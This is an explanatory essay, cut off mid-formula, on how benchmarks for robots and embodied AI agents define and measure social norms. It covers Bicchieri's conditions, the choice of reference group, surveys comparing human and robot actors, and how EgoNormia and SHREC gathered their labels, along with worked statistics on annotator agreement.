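# Measuring the social norms that robots and other embodied AI agents should follow

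## What a social norm is and why a robot benchmark needs to measure one

A social norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group believe the group holds for a given situation. For example, passengers let others off the train before they board, and guests knock before they open a bedroom door. Nobody enacts these rules, and few people write them down. Robots now encounter them because they have begun to share pavements, corridors, lifts and kitchens with people. To test whether a robot behaves acceptably, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring the results. The scoring rule needs a right answer for every case, and for everyday manners somebody first has to find out what that answer is.

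### Finishing a task and doing it acceptably

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a household or delivery robot. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes wearable devices that perceive their surroundings, but norms of conduct matter most for machines that move among people.

Many of these machines rely on a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system, in which a vision-language model observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress until the robot has finished, while a second model turns images and language into motor commands. The vision-language model therefore makes most of the choices that bystanders would notice, such as whether to wait or squeeze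 past, and a benchmark can test that model on video or in a simulator without a physical robot.

Testing whether a robot completes its task, long the obvious thing to measure, doesn't show whether it follows social norms along the way. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests both in 550 simulated scenes where an agent can reach an ordinary goal by either respecting a norm or breaking it, for instance by using the crosswalk or cutting straight across the road. The instruction states only the goal, but evidence for the norm is visible in the scene. The benchmark scores the goal and the norm separately, and a breach counts even if the agent later reaches the goal. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of 1,650 trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 trials, nearly half, the model reached the goal but broke the norm. Compliance rose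 to 43.9% with a hint at the general kind of norm and to 63.8% when the exact rule was stated, so the models could often follow norms that they didn't apply unprompted.

Stronger models have appeared since, and they do well when they are given the rule. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated six weeks of household life with a robot. One week covers a family's Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot is told the family's customs in advance. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 87% of those episodes and GPT-6 Astra passed 85%. (These scores are not comparable with the 24.7% above, because NormAct withheld the rule.) *LUDIUS* then reversed the customs in 11 episodes, so that the robot should serve the children before the elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original custom, it also passed under the reversed one. A model that can serve either generation first,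 as instructed, is good at following norms, but someone still has to know which norm the family holds, and so does whoever writes the test.

Developers have practical reasons to care about social norms. *Look Further* (2026) describes a delivery robot for residential buildings in Toyota's Woven City. Its developers aimed to make it polite, as well as safe and smooth, before it went into service. Instruments can measure a safe distance or a smooth path, but politeness depends on what the people in the corridor think.

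### Five things people call a norm

However, "what people think" can refer to several different facts, and these can conflict. Suppose a young passenger on a crowded bus stays seated while an old man stands. Most of the regular riders privately see no harm in this, since the man looks fit and an offer might embarrass him, but each of them believes the other riders think one should offer the seat. A visitor to the city believes the riders expect an offer only from people in the marked priority seats. Most passengers in fact stay seated, and nobody says anything to them.

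| Term | Meaning | On the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | What one person thinks is appropriate, whatever others think | Most regulars: staying seated is fine |
| Normative expectation | What a person believes others think is appropriate | Regulars: one should offer the seat. Visitor: only from a priority seat |
| Social norm | A standard of behaviour that members of a group believe the group holds for a given situation | Offer the seat |
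| Descriptive norm | What people in a group commonly do, whether or not they approve of it | Stay seated |
| Enforced norm | A norm whose breach people respond to, by remark, glare, avoidance, complaint or penalty | None, since nobody reacts |

Researchers also call a personal view a first-order belief and a normative expectation a second-order belief, meaning a belief about other people's beliefs. A social norm exists where members of a group largely share the same normative expectations, so the visitor can be wrong about the norm on this bus.

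The regulars have made a different mistake, about one another's personal views. This is called pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a real example, a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. On the bus, a benchmark built on the riders' personal views would record staying seated as acceptable, while one built on their normative expectations would record it as rude, without a measurement error in either.

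Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, argue that one cannot identify a social norm just by watching what people do. For example, a norm against working mothers could explain why women in some country work fewer paid hours than men, but so could lower wages for women, or a difference in how much men and women value time at home. The behaviour looks the same in each case. Likewise, the seated passengers on the bus may be tired or may not have noticed the old man. Hours of footage would establish the descriptive norm but not the social norm.

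Görges and Nosenzo also point out that a norm attaches some degree of approval or disapproval to every available act, including the acts it discourages. Two groups may agree that a passenger should offer the seat, yet one may consider staying seated outrageous and the other only slightly rude. The rule "offer your seat" doesn't capture this difference, so it makes sense to ask people to rate particular acts on a scale.

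Accounts differ on how central enforcement is to a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as group rules that typically show up in regular behaviour, which social sanctions and social pressure keep in place. Other writers allow for social norms that nobody enforces, and the bus example includes one. Some enforcement is also easy to miss if one looks only for angry remarks, because a pedestrian may respond to a badly parked robot by stepping around it in silence and complaining that evening. Chicago has about 100 delivery robots, and the city added a category to its 311 line for residents' concerns about them, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

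### Bicchieri's conditions

The table leaves open when a rule has enough of a hold on a group to count as a social norm at all. Economists who measure norms often go back to the answer of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, she considers a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. The situation must be one in which people's interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. R is then a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

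1. *Contingency.* The person knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to follow R in such situations, on condition that
   - (a) they believe that a sufficiently large part of P follows R (empirical expectations), and
   - (b) they believe that a sufficiently large part of P expects them to follow R (normative expectations), or
   - (b′) they believe that a sufficiently large part of P expects them to follow R, prefers that they do, and may sanction their behaviour (normative expectations with sanctions).

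Bicchieri does not set a number for "sufficiently large". People differ in how much conformity they need to see, and the condition is met for each person when they believe that the group has passed their own threshold.

The preference for following a social norm has to be conditional. Most people brush their teeth whether or not they think others do, so toothbrushing is a shared habit, not a social norm. We can test for this by asking whether a person would still want to follow the rule after learning that others had stopped following it or no longer expected it.

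The definition also distinguishes whether a norm exists from whether people follow it. For the norm to exist, enough people must have the conditional preference, and for people to follow it, enough of them must also believe that the conditions hold. On the bus, for example, the regulars might gladly stand up if they saw others doing so. They would then meet condition 2, and the norm would exist. But if they saw everyone seated, they would conclude that (a) fails and stay seated too. A social norm can therefore exist even when the descriptive norm is the opposite. Bicchieri gives the example of bribery, which in some countries is widespread and tolerated even though many people personally condemn it and the law forbids it. Someone who knew only a citizen's personal view of bribery would predict that citizen's conduct poorly.

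*Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding definition, close to the one in the table, under which a commonly believed standard is enough to count as an injunctive social norm, as distinct from a descriptive one. That is usually sufficient for a benchmark that asks whether an act is acceptable, because the benchmark scores the robot's conduct and does not have to predict whether people conform. The full set of conditions is worth using to find out why people follow a rule, or what would make them stop.

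According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood offer a rival account, in which a principle is a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members personally support it and a significant proportion know that this is so. On that view the bus has no norm of offering one's seat, because few of the riders privately endorse it. On Bicchieri's view it may well have one. A survey cannot settle which account is right, but it can collect the data that either one needs by asking people both for their personal view and for what they believe others think.

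### Ground truth when no authority holds the answer

Ground truth is the answer a benchmark treats as correct when it scores a model. It is easy to define for a photograph of a cat, because the animal in front of the camera determines the correct label. If nine people label the photograph "cat" and one labels it "dog", the tenth person made a mistake, and removing that label improves the dataset.

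The correct judgment about the bus seat depends on a fact about people, namely what a certain group believes. That doesn't make the answer arbitrary. The visitor got it wrong, and a robot engineer who consulted only her own sense of manners might too. But the builder of the benchmark has to name a reference group, the people whose norm the benchmark measures, because Bicchieri's definition allows the same rule to be a norm in one population and not in another. Someone who gives a dissenting answer may have misread the scene, or the answer may be good evidence that the group is divided. The correct answer can also change over time. For example, smoking in public without asking permission was once unremarkable.

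Some questions about how a robot should behave hardly need a survey. In one LUDIUS episode, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice, and the robot passes only if it moves the cup out of reach. Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome, and they acknowledge that this simplifies situations in which several responses would be appropriate. They also checked their automatic grader against three people hired to label material, and it agreed with the majority on about 90% of the scoring items they sampled. This agreement is evidence that the grader can judge whether a reply met the written criterion, but it doesn't show whether a real household would endorse that criterion.

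In NormAct's trials with used dishes, the models never washed them unprompted, although they reached the stated goal in 64.7% of those trials. This may well be bad manners, but some households may prefer that the robot leave the dishes alone. The score would be zero in either case, so finding out which explanation is right requires asking the households. Zhao and colleagues describe their scores as reflecting behaviour that the benchmark defines, not a universal standard.

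### A robot in a lift

Lifts make a good test case because almost everyone has opinions about them, but few people have rules for using them. Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring machine like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators*, watched people use lifts and found many social nuances in this seemingly simple activity. Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025), in *Robots waiting for the elevator*, tried to teach a robot where it may acceptably wait for a lift. They relied on expert labels, which were expensive to gather because the expert had to understand the social norms, the robot and the service it performs.

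Consider, then, a delivery robot that reaches a lift as people are boarding. It lets them go first, gets in last, and stands close to the passengers. One hundred people give their own view of what the robot did:

| Personal view of the robot's behaviour | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 10 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 30 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 45 |
| Very appropriate | 15 |
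| Total | 100 |

The figures in the table are invented. Of the 100 people, 60 find the behaviour appropriate to some degree and 40 do not. The most common answer, "somewhat appropriate", comes from fewer than half of the 100. The table records each person's own view, but not what they believe the others would answer or whether any of the 40 would say something to the robot's operator.

There are three main ways to turn a scene like this into ground truth. In annotation, a small number of annotators mark the right behaviour. For *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), for example, people verified the most appropriate of several possible next actions in a video clip. In a vignette survey, a larger number of respondents read a short description of the situation and the act, then judge the act. In paid prediction, respondents earn money when their rating of the act matches the most common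 rating given by others. The Krupka-Weber method is the standard form of paid prediction.

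## Choosing whose norm to measure, and whether it applies to robots

The invented table of a hundred opinions about the robot in the lift doesn't show who the hundred people were, exactly what question they answered, or whether they would have said the same about a human courier. A designer has to settle these points before collecting any labels, because each can change whether an act is judged acceptable.

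Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm as a tuple, N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩. S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is an operator that prescribes or prohibits the action, with a force f that reflects how strongly members demand it of one another, and P is the extent to which they comply. If S or C changes, so does the norm. Their method is therefore to fix the community and the robot's role before asking people what they expect. However, the tuple has no separate element for who performs the action, so it leaves open whether "stand close to the other passengers" is the same action when a robot does it as when a person does.

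### Users, bystanders and owners

Suppose that 50 of the hundred people live in the building and receive parcels from the robot, while the other 50 are visitors who only share the lift with it. Suppose also that 38 of the residents and 22 of the visitors find its behaviour appropriate. The total is still 60. But a benchmark with the residents as its reference group would record the behaviour as acceptable, with 76% in favour, and one with the visitors would record it as unacceptable, with 44%. (These figures are invented too.)

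Researchers have mostly studied users. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, point out that cleaning and delivery robots may mainly meet people who never chose to deal with them. They surveyed 345 adults in Germany and Japan as potential bystanders, using a picture and description of a cleaning robot about a metre long. Mean acceptance of such robots in the respondent's city was 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. These ratings measure acceptance of the robot's presence, so someone who gave a high rating could still object to a robot that crowds them in a lift.

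The same person can answer differently as a user and as an onlooker. In *When Should AI Read the Room?*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 200 US adults rate scenarios such as an agent that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents rated how glad they were that a service existed for others 0.20 higher than how willing they were to seek it out for themselves. A city-wide poll of support would therefore probably overstate how much people want such services in their own homes.

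Ownership also complicates the choice of whose norm to measure. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) distinguishes a robot that the patient bought from one that a hospital sent home with the patient or that a worried relative paid for. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports that the same group, the Open Roboethics initiative, polled more than 320 readers on that question and found that the answer depended on who owned the robot. In the lift, the building's management may own the robot and a resident may be waiting for the parcel, while the passengers have no stake in the delivery.

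One could also ask experts. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* describes a 2022 project that surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot sorting pills with an older adult and playing a game with a child. The ordinary adults gave their own ethical choices, while the experts applied formal ethical frameworks. Giving the groups different tasks is reasonable if the aim is to collect ideas for a robot's design, but any disagreement between the groups could then come from the people or from the task. A benchmark designer who wants to compare groups should ask them the same question.

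For conduct in a shared lift, the best reference group is probably everyone who regularly rides it, whether or not they receive deliveries, because they hold expectations of one another there. For a private kitchen, it is the household. A whole country is less suitable because it mixes people who meet delivery robots every day with people who have never seen one, even though survey companies can sample it.

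### Appropriate, fair, or what the robot should do

A passenger might judge the same few seconds of the robot's behaviour in three ways. They might think it was fair that the robot boarded last and inappropriate that it stood so close, but still think it should have taken that lift because somebody upstairs was waiting.

People's judgments about whether an action is permissible can differ from their judgments about whether it should be done. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) gave 1,002 US adults a moral dilemma about a mine train that has lost its brakes and will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Each participant said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. For 13% of participants, the two judgments differed, with 89 answering that diverting it was impermissible but should happen and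 43 that it was permissible but should not. The first combination isn't necessarily confused, since someone can think that every option is wrong and that one of them is the least bad.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues found another effect of wording when they showed 100 people pictures of places and asked whether particular actions were, for example, "supposed" to be done there or "forbidden". Participants almost unanimously recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the place, and rejected about half of those borrowed from other places. They distinguished local prohibitions from borrowed ones much less sharply. A benchmark that covers only what is forbidden in a lift would therefore probably miss many of the norms specific to lifts.

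The answer format also matters. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a pilot survey in which eight people considered twelve versions of a scene where a delivery robot and a person both need a lift. They ranked four behaviours: yielding, doing nothing, refusing to yield, and explaining the errand and asking whether the person is in a hurry. When the mail was urgent, respondents ranked talking to the person first and doing nothing last. When it was ordinary, they wanted the robot to yield, whoever the person was. Researchers then trained a robot on these rankings. A ranking identifies the best of the four behaviours, but it cannot show whether the second-best, or any of them, was acceptable. The sample of eight was also too small to establish a norm, though it was enough to try out the questionnaire.

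### Person or robot at the switch

The lift pilot also asked only about a robot. According to Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?*, the robot could not ride with a person for safety reasons. A human courier would squeeze in, so ordinary lift etiquette doesn't directly settle what the robot should do. To find out whether people judge a robot as they would judge a person, researchers have to put both in the same situation, and much of the research that does this uses life-and-death dilemmas.

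*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people, using the mine train with either a repairman or a repair robot at the switch. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one miner to save four. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three further studies, in which people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the train, while the reverse was true for a human. The more human-like a robot looked, the closer people's judgments of it were to their judgments of a human. "A robot" is therefore too vague a description, and a survey should show respondents which robot it means.

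Chen and Xie's larger experiment makes the difference look smaller. In both the repairman and robot conditions, 71.1% of participants found diverting the train permissible. When asked whether the agent should do it, 73.1% said yes for the repairman and 78.7% for the robot. This gap is in the same direction as the 2015 finding but is not statistically significant (p = 0.143). However, the experiment had only about 250 people per condition, and a standard calculation shows that reliably detecting a 5.6-point gap would take roughly 900. The result therefore rules out a very large difference but not a modest one.

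Adding that the company's engineers had programmed the robot had a clearer effect. Only 61.8% of participants then found the robot's action permissible, and 68.3% thought it should act that way. When participants judged the engineers for programming it that way, the figures were 62.9% and 65.3%. Chen and Xie therefore distinguish between how a person ought to act, how an AI system ought to act in the same situation, and how a designer ought to program it. A label such as "the robot should wait for the next lift" could refer to the AI system's action or the designer's choice, and merely mentioning the manufacturer might change the label.

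People care about whom a robot saves as well as how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent accident victim than when it rescued two people who were to blame for the accident, and the same pattern appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. What people seem to expect of robots therefore depends partly on the options in the dilemma.

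### A machine that divides money for someone

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, moved from deaths to small sums of money, and from lone robots to machines that act on a person's behalf. Their first experiment used the dictator game, in which participant A divides £10 with participant B, who cannot refuse. From a representative British sample, 576 people judged a human A, and 577 judged a language model to which A had delegated the decision. They rated all eleven possible splits under the Krupka-Weber method of paid prediction, so the answers mainly reflect normative expectations. On a scale from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate), the regression estimates imply these mean ratings:

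| Amount given to B | Person divides | Language model divides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| £3 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| £7 | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | +0.07 |

Participants rated the equal split highest for both the person and the model, but they rated the model significantly lower on eight of the eleven splits, those from £0 to £7. This difference can change a benchmark's results. If the designer counts any mean rating above zero as acceptable, giving £4 is acceptable for a person but falls just short for a model.

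An equal division is hard to fault, so the lower rating for £5 suggests that some people object to the model making the decision at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies that found such an aversion in driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because machines lack a complete mind. But a blanket objection would lower every rating, and the gap disappears for the most generous divisions. The instructions may explain this, since they said that the model itself would receive the £10 and keep whatever it didn't give away. A machine has no obvious use for money, and nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when the model was dividing it. The experiment is therefore an imperfect test of how people would judge a delegate that keeps the money for its owner.

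The second experiment, with 1,505 US adults, used the ultimatum game, where B can reject A's offer and leave both with nothing. Participants rated rejections about equally appropriate whether B or a model acting for B made them. When a model made the offers for A, participants found it more appropriate for B to reject generous offers, those of $6 or more, by 0.12 to 0.17 points. For lower offers there was no significant difference. Niszczota and Antoniou read this as disapproval of a machine that is unfair to the person it works for. A similar problem arises at the lift, where a robot that yields to every passenger all afternoon is polite to them but keeps the resident waiting for the parcel.

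### Household robots

Everyday conduct is closer to what most embodied benchmarks need. *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani et al., 2019) describes a survey of 301 US and 435 Chinese respondents. The survey covered 15 household scenarios, six of which the paper reports. Respondents rated each of the robot's possible actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

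In one scenario the robot keeps to the right of a hallway and meets a person coming towards it on the same side. Both groups preferred that it move aside, though Chinese respondents objected less to it holding its course (3.34, against 2.65 from US respondents). Respondents were even less willing to let it do so when the other person was elderly or disabled. If an emergency arose while the owner was in the bathroom, US respondents preferred that the robot barge in (5.35) rather than knock first (4.32), whereas Chinese respondents slightly preferred knocking (4.79 against 4.56). When a dinner guest might be allergic to a dish, both groups thought it best to tell only the host. But US respondents rated doing nothing at 1.66 and Chinese respondents rated it at 4.21, a difference Li and colleagues attribute to different attitudes to food allergy.

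Much of this resembles ordinary good manners. However, the survey cannot show that human norms carry over to robots, because respondents did not rate how a person should behave in the same scenes. This matters most when the robot witnesses an accident for which its owner may be responsible. Respondents rated giving evidence only on the owner's instruction (5.40) above always telling the truth (4.71). They would probably not say the same of a housekeeper who saw the accident. Respondents also imagined themselves as the owner, and the injured party might well have put the truth first. The survey also measured personal views rather than normative expectations.

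### The human norm for the role, or a norm for machines

One argument for holding robots to human norms is based on how people treat them. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) regards it as established that people treat robots as social actors and expect them to comply with social norms, and it cites experiments in which participants trusted a robot more when it followed the norms of their own culture. Another argument is practical. Passengers already know how couriers behave in lifts, so they can anticipate a robot that does the same without learning new rules. In the studies above, people usually judged the same act best for humans and robots. They wanted the money split equally in both cases, and most of them wanted the train diverted in both cases.

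The opposing view is that people hold separate norms for machines. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, attribute to Kahn a theory that puts robots in a category of their own, distinct from both living agents and other machines. Robots do differ from couriers in ways that affect manners. For instance, a robot doesn't get tired of waiting, and it may record what it sees. When Mathur and colleagues asked what a home robot might use and store, between 42.0% and 76.5% of respondents would allow speech or video from active interactions, depending on the type of data, who controlled the robot and where the data went. Only 4.5% to 23.0% would allow continuous recording, though nobody demands that a human helper stop listening to what is said in the room.

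Benchmark labels copied from human conduct can be wrong for robots even if the same norm applies to both. A defender of the human norm can point out that people would also object to a human helper with a hidden microphone, so the norm is the same ("don't record people in their homes") and only the facts about the actor differ. That is a good philosophical argument, but the verdict on the act has still changed. At present, labels for people look like a sensible first draft where the test is to pick the best act. They are riskier where the test is whether each separate act is acceptable, since that is where Niszczota and Antoniou found the differences.

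To separate the two positions, researchers would need to randomly assign respondents to the same everyday scene with a person, a robot, or a robot acting for a named person, and have them rate several acts. If the human norm carries over, the ratings should agree within a margin set in advance; a non-significant difference in a small sample would not show this. If people just dislike having a machine in the job, ratings should fall by a similar amount for every act, and researchers could detect this with a separate question about whether a robot should be doing the job. If people hold separate norms for robots, the acts should rank differently, or some should become unacceptable while the ratings of others barely change. The description also has to specify the robot's size, competence and recording, so that respondents don't assume different facts. In Mathur and colleagues' survey, acceptability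 varied by 0.15 across situations and by only 0.05 across a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a remotely operated one, but the survey didn't include a human for comparison. Since 72.5% of its respondents had never used a robot, it would be worth repeating any such experiment with people who have shared a building with one for a year.

### What to write down before collecting labels

For the lift, a designer's specification might read as follows:

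1. Reference group: everyone who rides this building's lifts at least once a week, including people who receive no deliveries.
2. Situation: a weekday morning, four people boarding, room for one more, an ordinary parcel.
3. Actor: an autonomous delivery robot, with a photograph and its dimensions, that belongs to the building's management and is bringing a resident's parcel. It makes no recordings.
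4. Acts: board last and stand close to the passengers; board last and stay by the door; ask before boarding; wait for the next lift.
5. Question: "How socially appropriate is it for the robot to do this?", on a four-point scale, with a separate rating for each act.
6. Type of belief: normative expectations as the ground truth, with personal views collected alongside.
7. Human comparison: a random half of the respondents judge a human courier instead, and the designer states in advance how large a difference would rule out using labels for people.

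## How benchmarks label scenes and video clips

Following the lift specification would mean asking the people who ride that lift what they believe the other riders find appropriate. Current benchmarks rarely do this. Their labels come from a few hired annotators, from rules that their designers wrote and then checked on people, or from language models. A program can score answers against any of these labels, but the labels differ a lot in how much they reveal about what any group of people thinks.

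### EgoNormia: two annotators and a video clip

Rezaei and colleagues describe the making of EgoNormia in enough detail to follow it step by step. Each question shows a first-person video clip that stops just before a social interaction, and asks what the person wearing the camera should do next. In one clip a hiking companion is stuck in the mud. The options are to step in and help free the boot, to keep a distance and offer encouragement, to go to dry ground and act as an anchor, to find another route, or none of these. The label is the anchor. The procedure ran as follows:

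1. *Clips.* The source was Ego4D, a collection of 3,650 hours of first-person footage of everyday activities with written narration. The team looked for moments that involved several people, left out games, and took up to three examples of each combination of activity and verb. This gave 4,446 samples.
2. *Candidate actions.* A vision-language model described each clip. GPT-4o then wrote the action it considered most appropriate, changed the situation in three ways, and wrote the best action for each changed version.
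3. *Filtering.* Language models removed actions that were harmful or impossible, and questions that a model could answer without seeing the clip.
4. *Validation.* Two annotators watched each clip, chose the best action and the best reason for it, and marked which other actions were sensible. They could write their own answer if none of the options fitted. They then saw what the person in the video did, but could no longer change their choice.
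5. *Reconciliation.* Where the two annotators disagreed or wrote a new answer, the authors edited the question or rejected it. They then checked the remaining questions for difficulty and variety.

At the end 1,853 questions remained, so the process had rejected 58.3% of the samples.

The second step makes the questions hard. In the example the team gave GPT-4o, somebody walks a dog beside a road, and the best action is to guide it along the sidewalk on a leash. If the walker is blind and the dog is a guide dog, the best action is to let the dog lead. The wrong options are right in some other situation, so a model can't find the answer just by ruling out the rude ones. Rezaei and colleagues took this idea from NormBank, a 2023 text collection that records how acceptable behaviour changes with the details of a situation.

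The annotators came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Of 350 people who took a screening test, a third passed, and 90 did the main task. They earned $0.40 per clip, and the median clip took them 76 seconds. For 3,095 annotations that comes to about $1,240, plus $350 for the screening and whatever the platform charged, which is very cheap for a dataset of this size. (Two annotations for each of the 1,853 final questions would make 3,706, so either some questions received fewer than two or one annotation sometimes served for several questions.)

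To pass the screening, people had to identify the best actions and reasons, among other things, so somebody must have chosen the right answers beforehand. The test will have removed people who click at random, but it may also have removed careful people who disagreed with those answers because their manners are different.

EgoNormia's labels reflect the personal views of 90 Prolific workers in the United States, who each chose the action they considered best. Rezaei and colleagues describe the footage as covering a wide range of cultures, but they acknowledge that the annotators were all in one country and ask users to check that the dataset suits their purpose. *NormViz* (2026), an image benchmark, covers 16 countries and reports scores for each one separately.

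EgoNormia's labels concern people, not robots. The model that described the clips was instructed to ignore any robotic features and interpret each scene as if a human were acting. Using EgoNormia to judge a robot therefore assumes that the same norms apply to robots.

### What people and models scored on it

People scored 92.4% on EgoNormia. The best model scored 45% in the first version of Rezaei and colleagues' paper, from February 2025. The top score rose to 53.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) in the June version and 53.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) in the version published at a conference that July. These scores count only answers in which the model chose both the right action and the right reason. The models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

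The same tests also asked models to pick out every sensible action. This matters more for robots, because a robot often can't carry out the best action when somebody is in the way or its arm doesn't reach, and it then needs to know which others are acceptable. The score was the number of actions on both the model's list and the annotators' list, divided by the number on either. People scored 85.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at choosing the single best action, scored 46.4, while giving the same fixed answer to every question would have scored 40.5. GPT-4o was much worse at choosing the best action but scored 59.6 here. A model that is better at choosing the best action therefore isn't necessarily better at identifying all the acceptable ones, and a single accuracy figure covers only one of these skills.

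Rezaei and colleagues also wrote 11 questions about footage from a robot assistant, such as whether to wait until a person has fully extended their arm before taking a plate. People got 8 of the 11 right (73%). GPT-4o got 1 right, or 5 when it could first look up similar EgoNormia examples. The drop from 92.4% to 73% doesn't show that people are less sure about robots, because the questions were meant to be especially difficult and 11 is far too few. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 11 runs from about 39% to 94%.

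### SHREC: three annotators and a real robot

In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) judged a robot directly, which avoided the problem of carrying labels over from people. Their 403 videos show people talking to Jibo, a tabletop robot that can speak, turn its head and body and show things on a screen, but can't move around or pick anything up. The footage comes from three earlier studies. In one, the robot exchanged personal stories with people, and in the other two it acted as a wellbeing coach, in student dormitories and in homes.

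Three undergraduate research assistants marked each stretch of video where the robot made a social error or showed social competence, producing all 10,353 annotations. They recorded which of seven attributes each stretch involved, such as emotion or turn-taking, explained their judgment and, for errors, wrote what the robot should have done. They worked from written definitions, met several times to discuss unclear cases, labelled the videos independently and then checked one another's work. More than one assistant had labelled the same stretch in 85.1% of the annotations, and in those cases they agreed 91.3% of the time.

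The agreement figure is high partly because it excludes errors that only one of the three annotators marked, since there was no second label to compare. Lee and colleagues also describe the remaining 8.7% as too subjective for full consensus, which suggests that they measured agreement after the annotators had discussed their labels.

A better test of the labels is whether other people reproduce them. To get a human score, Lee and colleagues gave people the video already cut into segments, with the same instructions as the models:

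| Task | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Error, competence or neither | 57% | 32% |
| Error or no error | 77% | 55% |
| Why it was an error (five options) | 63% | 55% |
| What the robot should have done (five options) | 54% | 48% |

The last row is closest to what a norm benchmark needs, and people matched the label in only about half of the cases. The wrong options there were corrections for other incidents that involved different attributes, so they might seem easy to rule out. Even models from 2025 or earlier came within six points of the people. A newer model that scored 60% on this task would beat the human score, but it would be hard to tell whether it understood better how robots should behave or had just learned the habits of three students.

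SHREC also has a reference-group problem. Lee and colleagues define a social error as a departure from what the *user* expects, but the annotators were watching other people's conversations. Someone who has lived with Jibo for a month may no longer mind a long pause that a student annotator marks as an error.

### How often two annotators agree about the lift

Agreement between annotators is informative only if we know how often they would agree about a weak norm. We can work this out from the lift example, in which 60 of the hundred people approved of the robot's behaviour and 40 did not. Suppose annotators are random draws from a large population with the same split.

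Two annotators agree if both approve or both disapprove:

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52

So they agree 52% of the time, barely more than two coins would. When they do agree, the shared label is sometimes the minority view:

0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31

In other words, 31% of the labels that two annotators agree on would record the robot's behaviour as inappropriate, although most people in the population approve of it. More annotators help, but slowly. With five, the majority of the panel matches the majority of the population if at least three of them approve:

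10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

The label is then wrong 32% of the time. It would take roughly 65 annotators to bring this down to 5%. With a stronger norm the picture is much better:

| Share of population that approves | Two annotators agree | Agreed labels that record the minority view | Majority of five matches the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 31% | 68% |
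| 75% | 63% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 1% | 99% |

Two annotators are therefore enough for norms that nearly everyone shares, such as letting people leave the lift before boarding. For a divided case they're close to useless, and a designer with only two labels per scene can't tell which kind of scene it is. (EgoNormia's annotators chose among five actions, and the authors reviewed the results, so these percentages don't apply to it directly.)

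All of this treats approval as yes or no. On the four-point scale, two people would give the same answer about the lift 32.5% of the time and neighbouring answers, such as "somewhat" and "very" appropriate, another 46.5% of the time. Counting those neighbouring answers as flat disagreement would be a mistake.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers usually report a statistic that corrects for chance, because two annotators who label almost everything "acceptable" will agree most of the time without looking at the scenes. Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics. It works with any number of annotators, allows for missing labels, and can count a disagreement between neighbouring answers as smaller than one between opposite answers. It is defined as

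α = 1 − D_o / D_e

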